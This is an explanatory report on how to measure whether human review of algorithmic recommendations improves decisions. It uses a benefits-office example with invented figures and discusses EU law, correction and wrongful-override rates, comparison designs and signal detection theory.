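# Measuring the effectiveness of human oversight of algorithmic recommendations

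## What makes human oversight effective

Human oversight of an algorithm means that a person supervises an automated system and can, at least formally, change what it does. Public agencies and companies use it when a program helps make important decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan, a job interview, release before trial or a welfare payment. The program proposes a decision, and a member of staff approves or changes it. Legislators in many countries now require such oversight as a safeguard against faulty or biased software. An organisation must measure the effect of oversight to know whether it improves decisions.

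In a benefits office, a program might compare the income declared in each claim with tax records and recommend paying or refusing the benefit. A caseworker must approve each decision before a letter goes out. She can change the decision in the software, and the office treats it as hers. A staff list is enough to establish that she is present, and her manager could demonstrate her power to change decisions by opening the software. Neither shows that her involvement improves outcomes, so that fewer people lose money they are owed and fewer receive money they are not. She could approve every recommendation, in which case the office would have reached the same decisions sooner without her, or she could change many of them and get most of those changes wrong.

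### From recommendation to decision

The program's output is a recommendation, which is a proposed decision, score or classification for one case that a person may accept or change. The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who sees the recommendation and has formal authority over the decision. Typically, the claim and the recommendation arrive together in her queue. She can open the evidence (payslips, a tenancy agreement, the tax record), compare it with the rules, and then confirm the recommendation or enter a different decision. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. She can also confirm a recommendation without opening the evidence, and the record of decisions doesn't show whether she did so after twenty minutes of reading or after five seconds.

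Judging whether a caseworker was right requires a ground truth, an independent standard for the decision. In benefits work, two senior officers might provide it by reworking the whole file without knowing what the program recommended or what the caseworker decided. The caseworker's override rate is the share of all recommendations that she changes, rightly or wrongly. Her correction rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she replaces with the right decision, and her wrongful override rate is the share of right recommendations that she replaces with a wrong one.

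Suppose a reviewer and her colleague each handle 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and each override 60 of the 1,000 (the figures are invented).

| | Caseworker | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations put right, of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Right recommendations replaced with a wrong decision, of 900 | 20 | 40 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Correction rate | 40% | 20% |
| Wrongful override rate | 2.2% | 4.4% |
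| Wrong decisions at the end | 80 | 120 |

Human oversight is effective when it measurably improves outcomes over what would happen without it. Suppose a program would make 100 wrong decisions on its own. A caseworker who reviews its recommendations reduces that number to 80, while her colleague increases it to 120. If every error counts the same, only the caseworker's oversight is effective. A manager who looks only at the override rate would miss this, because both override the program equally often.

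Two opposite tendencies affect these rates. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence, and it lowers the correction rate. It can lead people to follow bad advice when the file contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the program raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, and it raises the wrongful override rate. The same person can show both tendencies on different kinds of claims.

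A planted error is a recommendation known to be wrong that a tester places among a reviewer's cases to see whether she catches it. Review capacity is the number of recommendations that reviewers have time to check properly in a given period. If a caseworker has 30 hours a week for files and a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check 90 a week. Coverage is the share of incoming recommendations that she can check properly. If 300 arrive each week, her coverage is 30%.

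### "Meaningful" and "effective"

Regulators tend to ask for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight, often without defining either word. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defined both in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). Meaningful oversight is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture, and the person must be in a position to monitor the system in substance. Effective oversight is involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By this the EDPS means preventing or reducing harm, treating people more fairly, and improving the quality, reliability and accountability of decisions.

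The two definitions overlap considerably. "Meaningful" seems to describe what the person does and "effective" what results from it, but the EDPS includes better decisions in both definitions. Other writers treat the words as synonyms. Under either definition, a caseworker who reads every file carefully but improves no decisions falls short. The definitions don't specify how large an impact has to be or how to establish it. They also combine several benefits, although a reviewer might make decisions fairer but slightly less accurate.

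### Four conditions, and how each can fail

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define a reviewer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it (epistemic access), be able to carry out that action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). The EDPS adopts these conditions under plainer names (means to intervene, access to relevant information, agency and fitting intentions), but describes them as necessary without calling them sufficient.

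The caseworker can lose any one of them and keep her desk, her title and her place in the loop.

Effective oversight requires the means to intervene. Suppose a reviewer's screen has a button for changing the decision, but the payment run uses the program's figure whatever she enters, and her changes go into a log that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and give as examples a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a reviewer who must spend an hour on forms to override a decision still has the power to do so. How much power the person needs depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and report the fault to the supplier. An office can also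 take the power away without changing the software. According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or forbade overrides.

A reviewer who has the power to change a decision also needs grounds for doing so, and a screen that shows only a refusal and a risk score gives her none. If the program has matched the claimant to a namesake's tax record, an explanation of how it weighed the income would still look sensible, because the error is in the input. This is why Sterz and colleagues want reviewers to understand a system's inputs as well as its outputs, though only well enough for the task. Reviewers also need time, since a complete file is of little use to someone with four minutes to read it. The order in which they see information matters too, because a recommendation read first can act as an anchor and draw their attention to whatever in the file agrees with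 it.

Agency is harder to define because the two accounts of it differ. Sterz and colleagues mean that the person can choose any course open to her and follow it through, which she cannot do if she is exhausted or if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. By that definition, the caseworker loses agency around her 150th file of the day, after a long run of correct recommendations. The EDPS puts more weight on standing within the organisation, since an operator may not override the system if she fears the consequences of it later proving right. Either problem can occur without the other. Some obstacles are also hard to classify. If every override requires a written report and an approval requires none, Sterz and colleagues would count the effect as a fault in her intentions, while the EDPS's remarks on fear suggest a fault in her agency. Anyone investigating a low correction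 rate should probably focus more on finding the obstacle than on classifying it.

A caseworker who is alert, has a complete file and can override the system may still lack fitting intentions. For example, if her yearly appraisal counts closed cases, she has a reason to approve recommendations, because approval is the quickest way to close a case. The EDPS sees a similar problem in Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, where targets rewarded the number of notices. A reviewer may also have conflicting duties, such as protecting claimants from unfair refusals and keeping spending down, or may dislike some claimants and use her overrides against them. Employers have some influence over reviewers' intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on the psychology of work, maps its advice onto the same four conditions.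 It suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely, but says that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions.

The conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This does not show that they knew less, but it gives some reason to suspect that if an office took away the caseworker's real options, she might also pay less attention to the files.

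The four conditions are difficult to use as a checklist because the definitions of causal power and epistemic access require a "sufficient" amount, and the definition of intentions requires "fitting" ones. Sterz and colleagues leave these words vague on purpose, because different settings need different amounts. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and set aside the question of how much is enough. An inspector might find that the colleague in the table has a working button, full files, a quiet office and good intentions, and pass him on all four conditions, although he adds 20 errors to every thousand cases. Defenders of the definition can fairly reply that his knowledge was evidently not sufficient, but they can say so only after someone has counted the errors. The conditions are a good guide to why oversight fails, but evaluators still have to find out whether it does.

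### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bears directly on the caseworker. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions as explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law, each with safeguards. For the consent and contract exceptions, the safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

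Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the word "solely". Read literally, it lets an organisation avoid the article by employing someone to click "approve". Data protection authorities have tried to prevent this. The EU's former joint body of regulators said that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office said that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Britain has since replaced the article in its own version of the GDPR. The new Article 22A, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and requires those assessing this to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The EDPS, which says it is not interpreting the law, advises organisations whose staff rely heavily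 on recommendations to presume that the process is automated and to supervise it accordingly.

The EU's AI Act goes further into the reviewer's working conditions. Its Article 14 obliges those who supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, lists what the system must enable the people in charge to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

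- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements reflect three of the four conditions. The fourth, intentions, has little direct equivalent, as Sterz and colleagues observe, because the law regulates conduct.

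None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for employment, education, credit, law enforcement and deciding entitlement to public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system in service before its start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The caseworker's office could have until then if it already runs its program and doesn't change the design. The Omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR.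 Changes to the GDPR from the same package of proposals were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Neither text sets a measure of success. The test in Article 22 is whether a human took part. Article 14 uses the word "effectively" but then lists things that a person must be able to do, without setting a minimum correction rate, limiting wrongful overrides or requiring a comparison with the system working alone. An office could satisfy every item even if all its reviewers were like the colleague in the table. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail, but complying with them creates only a presumption of conformity, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to settle what "effective" requires.

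### An ability that people may lack

The gap also exists outside Europe. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2022), Green (2021) collected 41 documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk-assessment tools for criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, including all ten on the risk-assessment tools. Only seven call for "meaningful" human input, and none of them defines the term precisely.

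Green's main objection is that nearly all of these policies assume an ability for which there is little evidence. The documents that ask for meaningful input, as he reads them, expect reviewers to disagree with the algorithm when it is wrong, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for themselves. But he cites studies in which people, including officials, tended to make decisions worse when they overrode algorithms. He also cites experiments in which explanations of the algorithm did not help people use its predictions well and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. Automation bias, which interferes with independent weighing, persisted in other research despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. This suggests that a legal duty to help reviewers "remain aware" of the bias may do little to reduce it.

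Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, so he also expects trouble when they ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether someone else's prediction is sound can be harder than making one's own. In his view, the policies also call for consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the person without specifying which takes priority. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing. It upheld the sentence in that case on the ground that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Under that reasoning, the score cannot improve sentencing because it may not change any sentence.

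Some guidance warns, as a guard against rubber-stamping, that a process counts as automated if the humans agree with the algorithm too often. This test counts overrides without measuring whether they improve decisions. In the invented figures above, the colleague passes it as well as the caseworker does, even though his 60 overrides do harm.

Green's evidence is not enough to establish what any particular reviewer can do. His sources include experiments with laypeople and evidence from American judges and London police. He also mentions a study in which staff using the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Sterz and colleagues consider the same literature mixed and cite further cases of operators who caught a system's mistakes. Green doubts that better design could remove the problem, but he calls how much it could help an open empirical question.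 His argument about who should have to answer that question is stronger. At present an agency can cite the caseworker as its safeguard when it adopts the program, and blame her when a wrong refusal comes to light. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they are allowed to use the algorithm.

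## Choosing the outcome and the comparison

To produce the evidence Green asks for, an agency would have to decide what counts as a good decision and what to compare its reviewers' decisions with. Changing either choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the same reviewers are effective.

A benefits office has independently established the right answers for 1,000 claims (the figures are again invented). Caseworkers who see no recommendations decide 820 of them correctly. The algorithm would get 900 right if the office applied every recommendation automatically. Caseworkers who see the recommendation and make the final decision get 885 right.

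| Who decides | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 820 | 180 |
| Algorithm alone | 900 | 100 |
| Caseworkers with the algorithm | 885 | 115 |

The company that sells the program could claim that it saved the caseworkers 65 mistakes, and a manager who wants to abolish the review could claim that the caseworkers added 15 mistakes to the algorithm's. Both claims would be true, but the first leaves out how many mistakes the algorithm made alone, and the second leaves out how many the caseworkers made alone.

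### What two results can establish

Comparing assisted with unassisted caseworkers (885 against 820) measures the benefit of the advice. An office that must have a person decide every claim needs this comparison when it considers buying the program. The comparison doesn't show that human review is worth having, because caseworkers who mostly follow recommendations that are better than their own decisions will improve even if every change they make to those recommendations is a mistake.

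Comparing assisted caseworkers with the algorithm alone (885 correct decisions against 900) measures the effect of the review. If the office would otherwise let the algorithm decide, this comparison determines whether oversight is effective. On a plain count of mistakes it is not, because the assisted caseworkers made 15 more than the algorithm. The comparison doesn't show whether the office needed the algorithm. If unassisted caseworkers had decided 950 claims correctly and assisted ones 920, the review would have improved on the algorithm by 20 claims, but the office would still have done better without the algorithm.

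The remaining comparison, caseworkers alone against the algorithm alone (820 against 900), shows which is better if only one can decide. How well they could do together depends on how often they make mistakes on the same claims. If all 100 of the algorithm's mistakes are among the 180 claims that caseworkers would get wrong, someone who always picked the better of the two answers would get only 900 claims right. If the mistakes never coincide, that person would get all 1,000 right. If the mistakes are independent, both answers would be wrong on about 18 claims, and that person would get about 982 right.

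Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, treat beating the algorithm and beating the person as separate conditions. They write F for the final decision, A for the algorithm's, H for the person's own and X for the truth:

- Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X)
- Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X)

When both conditions hold, they call the result synergy; other writers call it complementarity. The benefits office meets only the condition of beating the person. A more accurate algorithm doesn't necessarily make synergy easier to reach. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which a large advantage for the algorithm can weaken people's efforts to correct it.

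Synergy seems to be uncommon. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that report all three results, and assisted people did best in only 16 of them. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property, which would count a gain of one claim in a thousand the same as a gain of 80, so an office also needs to know the size of the gain.

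*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people managing stock with advice from a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the better of the human-only and model-only results (0.484). Customer demand and stock arrivals were the same in every arrangement. However, people in the "human-only" arrangement still had recommendations from a conventional stock-planning algorithm. An evaluator therefore has to specify which tools people have in the human-only comparison. In the benefits office, caseworkers should probably have whatever tools they had before the program was introduced.

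### Keeping the cases the same

An office that compares this year's assisted decisions with last year's unassisted ones can't separate the effect of the program from a change in the claims. If the office instead scored the algorithm on one random batch of 1,000 claims and the assisted caseworkers on another, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of about 14 claims, so a gap of 15 could easily be due to chance. If it scored both on the same batch, the claims where a caseworker accepted the recommendation would cancel out, and only the overrides would affect the comparison.

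The algorithm's result is the easiest to obtain, because the office can run the program on every claim and store the recommendations without acting on them. Getting a caseworker's judgement both with and without advice is harder, since she can't forget a recommendation once she has read it. One solution is to ask her twice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reanalyses a public dataset in which participants stated their confidence in an answer before and after they saw the algorithm's. Asking twice gives two of the three results for the same person and case, but someone who has already committed to an answer may use advice differently from someone who reads the advice first.

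Random assignment avoids that problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025) used it in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. A risk-assessment tool produced a recommendation in all 1,891 cases, but the judge saw it in only about half, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge didn't see it and about 25% of those where the judge did, so the advice had some influence. But it did not measurably change the share of wrong decisions. The tool alone did worse than the judge because it would have demanded cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature.

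Those results are interim, and some comparisons are more precise than others. Randomisation let the researchers estimate the effect of the advice directly. For the tool alone, they could calculate only a range, because it never decided a case by itself and the relevant outcomes can be observed only for some decisions.

### When some mistakes are worse

So far, every mistake has counted the same. A wrongful refusal may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful grant costs the office money that it may partly recover. Suppose the office considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful grant.

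| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 × 5 + 40 = 340 |
| Caseworkers with the algorithm | 40 | 75 | 115 | 40 × 5 + 75 = 275 |

The assisted caseworkers are less accurate than the algorithm but do less harm. They make 20 fewer wrongful refusals and 35 more wrongful grants, perhaps because they give claimants the benefit of the doubt. Their oversight is therefore effective if the office measures harm, but not if it measures accuracy.

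This result depends on the weight of five. If a wrongful refusal is *w* times as bad as a wrongful grant, the total harm is 60*w* + 40 for the algorithm and 40*w* + 75 for the assisted caseworkers. The two are equal when *w* is 1.75, and above that the assisted caseworkers do less harm. A break-even point is often easier to use than an exact weight, because a manager who would choose three and a claimants' adviser who would choose ten can agree on the conclusion. In a preprint of the bail study, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) do something similar with statistical tests. They give releasing someone who then misbehaves a weight of 1 and vary the weight of unnecessary cash bail. The tests show at which weights the data rule out one of the two arrangements and at which the data are ambiguous.

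The weights should come from the organisation that is responsible for the outcome. In their model of hiring, McLaughlin and Spiess assign one cost to rejecting a good candidate and another to hiring a bad one. Both costs are the company's, but the manager may have different preferences, such as hiring people he gets along with. If an evaluator inferred the weights from the manager's choices, she would be grading him by his own preferences. An office should also set its weights before it sees any results. Otherwise, with the figures above, it could make the same caseworkers look good by choosing a weight of five or bad by choosing a weight of one.

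The office also needs to count the two kinds of mistake separately for caseworkers working alone. Their 180 mistakes would have a total harm score of 180 if all were wrongful grants and 900 if all were wrongful refusals. If no more than 23 were wrongful refusals, these caseworkers would do less harm than either alternative, despite making the most mistakes.

### Where the right answer comes from

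All of these counts require a ground truth. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between algorithms that predict future events, those that predict human judgements and those that predict facts. An evaluator can likewise use a later event, a human judgement or a fact as the standard for judging a decision.

Later outcomes, such as a loan default or a new arrest, don't depend on an evaluator's opinion of the file, but they are usually stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of re-arrest as a measure of reoffending and the cost of care as a measure of medical need. A sick person who can't get treatment would look healthy by the second measure, because little is spent on their care. The decision can also change the outcome. If a social worker heeds a warning and helps a family, the harm may never happen, and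 the warning will then look like a false alarm. In a benefits office, a successful appeal is good evidence that a refusal was wrong, but many people who were wrongly refused never appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a wrongful grant.

A panel of experts can judge every file, including those with no later outcome, but experts disagree. Guerdan and colleagues point out that ratings can vary substantially with who the raters are, the context and the instructions. An evaluator can at least report how often the experts agree. Experts who trained in the same office as the caseworkers may also share their mistakes. The panel would then favour the caseworkers and mark some of the algorithm's right answers as wrong. Panel errors matter most when differences are small. If the panel gets 20 claims in 1,000 wrong, its errors outnumber the 15 claims that separate the assisted caseworkers from the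 algorithm.

Verifiable facts provide the firmest standard. An employer's records can show whether a claimant had a second job in March, but not whether two people who share a flat count as a couple. An office that tested only claims with checkable answers would leave out much of the work that needs judgement, which may be where caseworkers are most useful. Laboratory experiments often have this limitation. Guerdan and colleagues mention tasks such as judging the nutritional content of food or counting objects in a picture, where the answer is known and no decision can affect it.

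They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and others, for finding the flaws in a standard. The test is to imagine an algorithm that predicts the chosen outcome perfectly and ask what problems would remain. If the outcome were a successful appeal, a perfect algorithm could identify every refused claimant who would appeal and win. The office could then pay those people and go on refusing equally deserving ones who would give up. When no single standard is good enough, the office can score all three arrangements against two standards and check whether their ranking changes.

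### An experiment with one result missing

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a task with a known answer. The 373 participants each read ten short statements about experiences such as surgery or a car accident, and judged whether each statement was truthful. The statements came from a dataset that recorded which ones were deceptive. Beside each statement, participants saw a verdict and confidence level from a lie-detection algorithm. The algorithm was fictitious, so the researchers could set its accuracy, which was 89% for one group and 54% for the other.

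Participants with the better algorithm had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76, while that algorithm alone had 0.90. Loconte and colleagues call these figures accuracy in their discussion, but an AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. By this measure, human involvement made the better algorithm's results considerably worse. With the weaker algorithm, participants scored 0.57 against 0.54 for the algorithm alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

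No group worked without advice, so the experiment can't establish whether the advice helped. It probably did for those with the better algorithm, since earlier research found that laypeople are about as accurate at detecting lies as they would be by guessing. But that research involved different people judging different statements. The 0.90 figure also isn't evidence that such an algorithm exists. According to Loconte and colleagues, real algorithms are 60% to 90% accurate and transfer poorly to new subjects.

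The experiment also leaves open how to weigh false accusations against missed lies. When the algorithm called a statement deceptive, participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement truthful, their ratings were only 5 points closer to "deceptive". Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants may have been cautious because a false accusation has harmful social consequences. The AUC gives false accusations no extra weight, so it can't show whether this caution did more harm than good. An insurer that considered a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed lie would need a separate count of each, as in the benefits office. The result also may not apply to the insurer's own investigators, because the participants earned nothing extra for being right and weren't told what would happen to the people they accused.

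### Accountability, fairness and the right to be heard

Accuracy, however weighted, may miss much of the reason for having a caseworker. Claimants may want a person to listen to them, and the public may want an official who answers for a refusal. Imai (2025), one of the researchers behind the bail study, said in a talk on it that even where human decisions are worse, people may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles for the human besides correcting errors, including justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking responsibility, keeping the system resilient and adding friction to the process. They want regulators to choose among these roles deliberately.

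Comparing 885 with 900 isn't enough to decide whether to keep the caseworkers, as the objection says. But employing a caseworker doesn't guarantee any of these other benefits, and an office can measure most of them.

Fairness is the outcome closest to what the office already measures. The office can count each kind of mistake for each group of claimants under all three arrangements. In the bail study, Ben-Michael and colleagues reported the effect of the advice separately for white and non-white people and for men and women, and found no significant improvement in any of these groups. The total cost can hide a serious disparity between groups. It would still be 275 if 30 of the assisted caseworkers' 40 wrongful refusals fell on a group that made a fifth of the claims. Measuring error rates in small groups requires a larger overall sample, since a few mistakes can change those rates considerably.

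To measure accountability, the office could take a sample of wrong decisions and check whether anyone had the authority, information and time to prevent each one. It could also check whether that person can explain the decision and how long the office took to correct it. A signature on the letter is poor evidence of accountability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making scapegoats of the people involved.

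To measure how well it respects the right to be heard, the office can count how many claimants had a chance to respond before the decision became final, how often a caseworker addressed what they said, and how often their response changed the result. It can also survey claimants, including those it refused, about whether anyone seemed to consider their circumstances. The best comparison may be with a fourth arrangement, in which the algorithm decides and any claimant can get a prompt hearing with an officer. If hearings serve claimants better than a caseworker who approves their files without contacting them, the right to be heard is a reason to offer hearings rather than to review every recommendation.

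By measuring these aims separately, the office can also see what it gives up for them. It might accept 15 more mistakes per thousand claims so that a named official can explain each decision. If so, it should test whether the officials can do this, for instance by asking them for the reasons behind a random sample of refusals.

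## Measuring responses to right and wrong recommendations

In the benefits office, caseworkers' review reduced the number of correct decisions from 900 to 885. To know what to change, a manager also needs to know how many of the algorithm's mistakes the caseworkers caught and how many new ones they made, neither of which can be worked out from these totals.

### The break-even point

Suppose an algorithm makes yes/no decisions and gets a share *a* of them right. Reviewers put right a share *d* of its wrong recommendations (the correction rate) and replace a share *f* of its right ones with wrong decisions (the wrongful override rate). A final decision is correct if the recommendation was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of cases, or if it was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*d*. This gives:

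- accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Accuracy without review is *a*, so review changes it by (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*. The change is positive only if:

- *d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of right recommendations for every wrong one. It is 9 for an algorithm that is 90% accurate, so reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one to improve on the algorithm. At 98% accuracy it is 49, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more right recommendations they could override. Reviewers who catch half the mistakes of such an algorithm still do harm if they override more than about 1% of its right recommendations.

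This condition treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If correcting a wrong recommendation prevents *k* times as much harm as overriding a right one causes, the office can divide the threshold by *k*.

### Two teams with the same override rate

The caseworkers who got 885 claims right are Team A. Team B reviews the same 1,000 recommendations.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations put right, of 100 | 30 | 60 |
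| Right recommendations spoiled, of 900 | 45 | 15 |
| Correct final decisions, of 1,000 | 885 | 945 |
| Override rate | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| *d*/*f* (break-even: 9) | 6 | 36 |

The override rate can't be used to distinguish the teams, just as it couldn't be used to distinguish the caseworker from her colleague. It probably appeals to offices because they can calculate it from their logs without knowing any of the right answers. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the range of accuracy that each override rate allows. With 75 overrides of a 90% accurate algorithm, a team could get between 825 claims right (if every override were a mistake) and 975 (if every one were a correction). Overriding 75 claims at random would leave about 840 right. Team A therefore has some skill at spotting mistakes, but the office would still get more claims right by accepting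 every recommendation.

A very high override rate is more informative because it can show that review does harm. The algorithm is wrong on only 100 claims, so a team that overrides more than 200 must spoil more recommendations than it corrects. With a 98% accurate algorithm, the same is true of any override rate above 4%. A low rate never guarantees a benefit. If Team B kept the same *d* and *f* with the 98% accurate algorithm, it would override under 3% of recommendations but still spoil about 16 while correcting 12.

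With yes/no decisions, an evaluator can use the override rate and the accuracy of the recommendations and of the final decisions to calculate how many overrides corrected errors and how many introduced them. The share of all cases that reviewers corrected is half the sum of the override rate and the change in accuracy. For Team A, that is (7.5% − 1.5%) / 2 = 3%. Schoeffer and colleagues applied this method to a 2021 experiment by Liu and others, in which people overrode about 14% of the recommendations of an algorithm that was right 67% of the time. Only 29% of their overrides were corrections, slightly fewer than random overriding would have produced. The method fails when there are more than two possible decisions, because a reviewer can then replace one wrong answer with another.

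Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of overrides, running from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given override rate to 1 for the best. Team A scores 0.4 and Team B 0.8. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend using the score to compare studies with different algorithms. This seems mistaken, because random overriding at the teams' rate would score 0.1 with a 90% accurate algorithm and 0.3 with a 70% accurate one, so the same score can reflect skill in one study and none in another.

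With a small sample, an evaluator who looks only at whether a reviewer got more right answers than the algorithm could also mistake a lucky reviewer for an effective one. If an algorithm is 60% accurate and a reviewer rejects five of its 100 recommendations at random, she has a 31% chance of finishing with more right answers than the algorithm.

### Ability to spot mistakes and readiness to override

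Team A's manager might tell the caseworkers to override more or less often. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, can predict whether either instruction would help. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The theory assumes that every file leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion about the recommendation. Wrong recommendations seem more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She overrides when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones is the distance between the two averages, written d′ ("d prime", which is different from the correction rate *d*). Her threshold, or criterion, is *c*:

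- d′ = z(*d*) − z(*f*)
- *c* = −½[z(*d*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a share into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A reviewer who overrides at random has a d′ of 0. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to override.

For Team A, d′ is −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1. For Team B it is 0.25 + 2.13, or about 2.4. Their criteria are similar, at 1.1 and 0.9, so the teams differ almost entirely in ability.

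If Team A's d′ stayed at 1.1 and its caseworkers adopted the best possible threshold, they would correct about eight mistakes and spoil about five right recommendations, for a total of 903 correct decisions. The office would gain only three correct decisions from paying people to read 1,000 files. If the caseworkers overrode more often than they do now, they would lose more than 15 claims. To get a worthwhile improvement, the manager has to raise d′, perhaps with better evidence or more time per file. Team B is already close to its best threshold. These predictions assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations, which may not be true of real files.

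Some changes to a system affect how readily people override recommendations without affecting how well they tell right ones from wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed one of their earlier experiments, in which some participants saw explanations of the algorithm's recommendations. People overrode 43.5% of recommendations when the explanations highlighted gendered features and 39% when they highlighted only features relevant to the task. About half of the overrides were right in both groups and in a third group that saw no explanations. An organisation that wanted more overrides could have counted the gendered explanations as a success.

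A person's threshold for deciding can also change while their accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI tools that recommend an answer with tools built around hypotheses. Participants were about equally accurate with both, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this. In a benefits office, such a shift could lead to fewer wrongful refusals and more wrongful grants without changing the total number of mistakes.

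### The reviewer's judgement before the recommendation

Team A accepted 70 wrong recommendations. In each case, the caseworker might have reached the same wrong answer by herself, or she might have had the right answer and abandoned it when she saw the algorithm's. The final decision is the same either way, so *d*, *f* and the d′ calculated from them can't be used to tell which happened.

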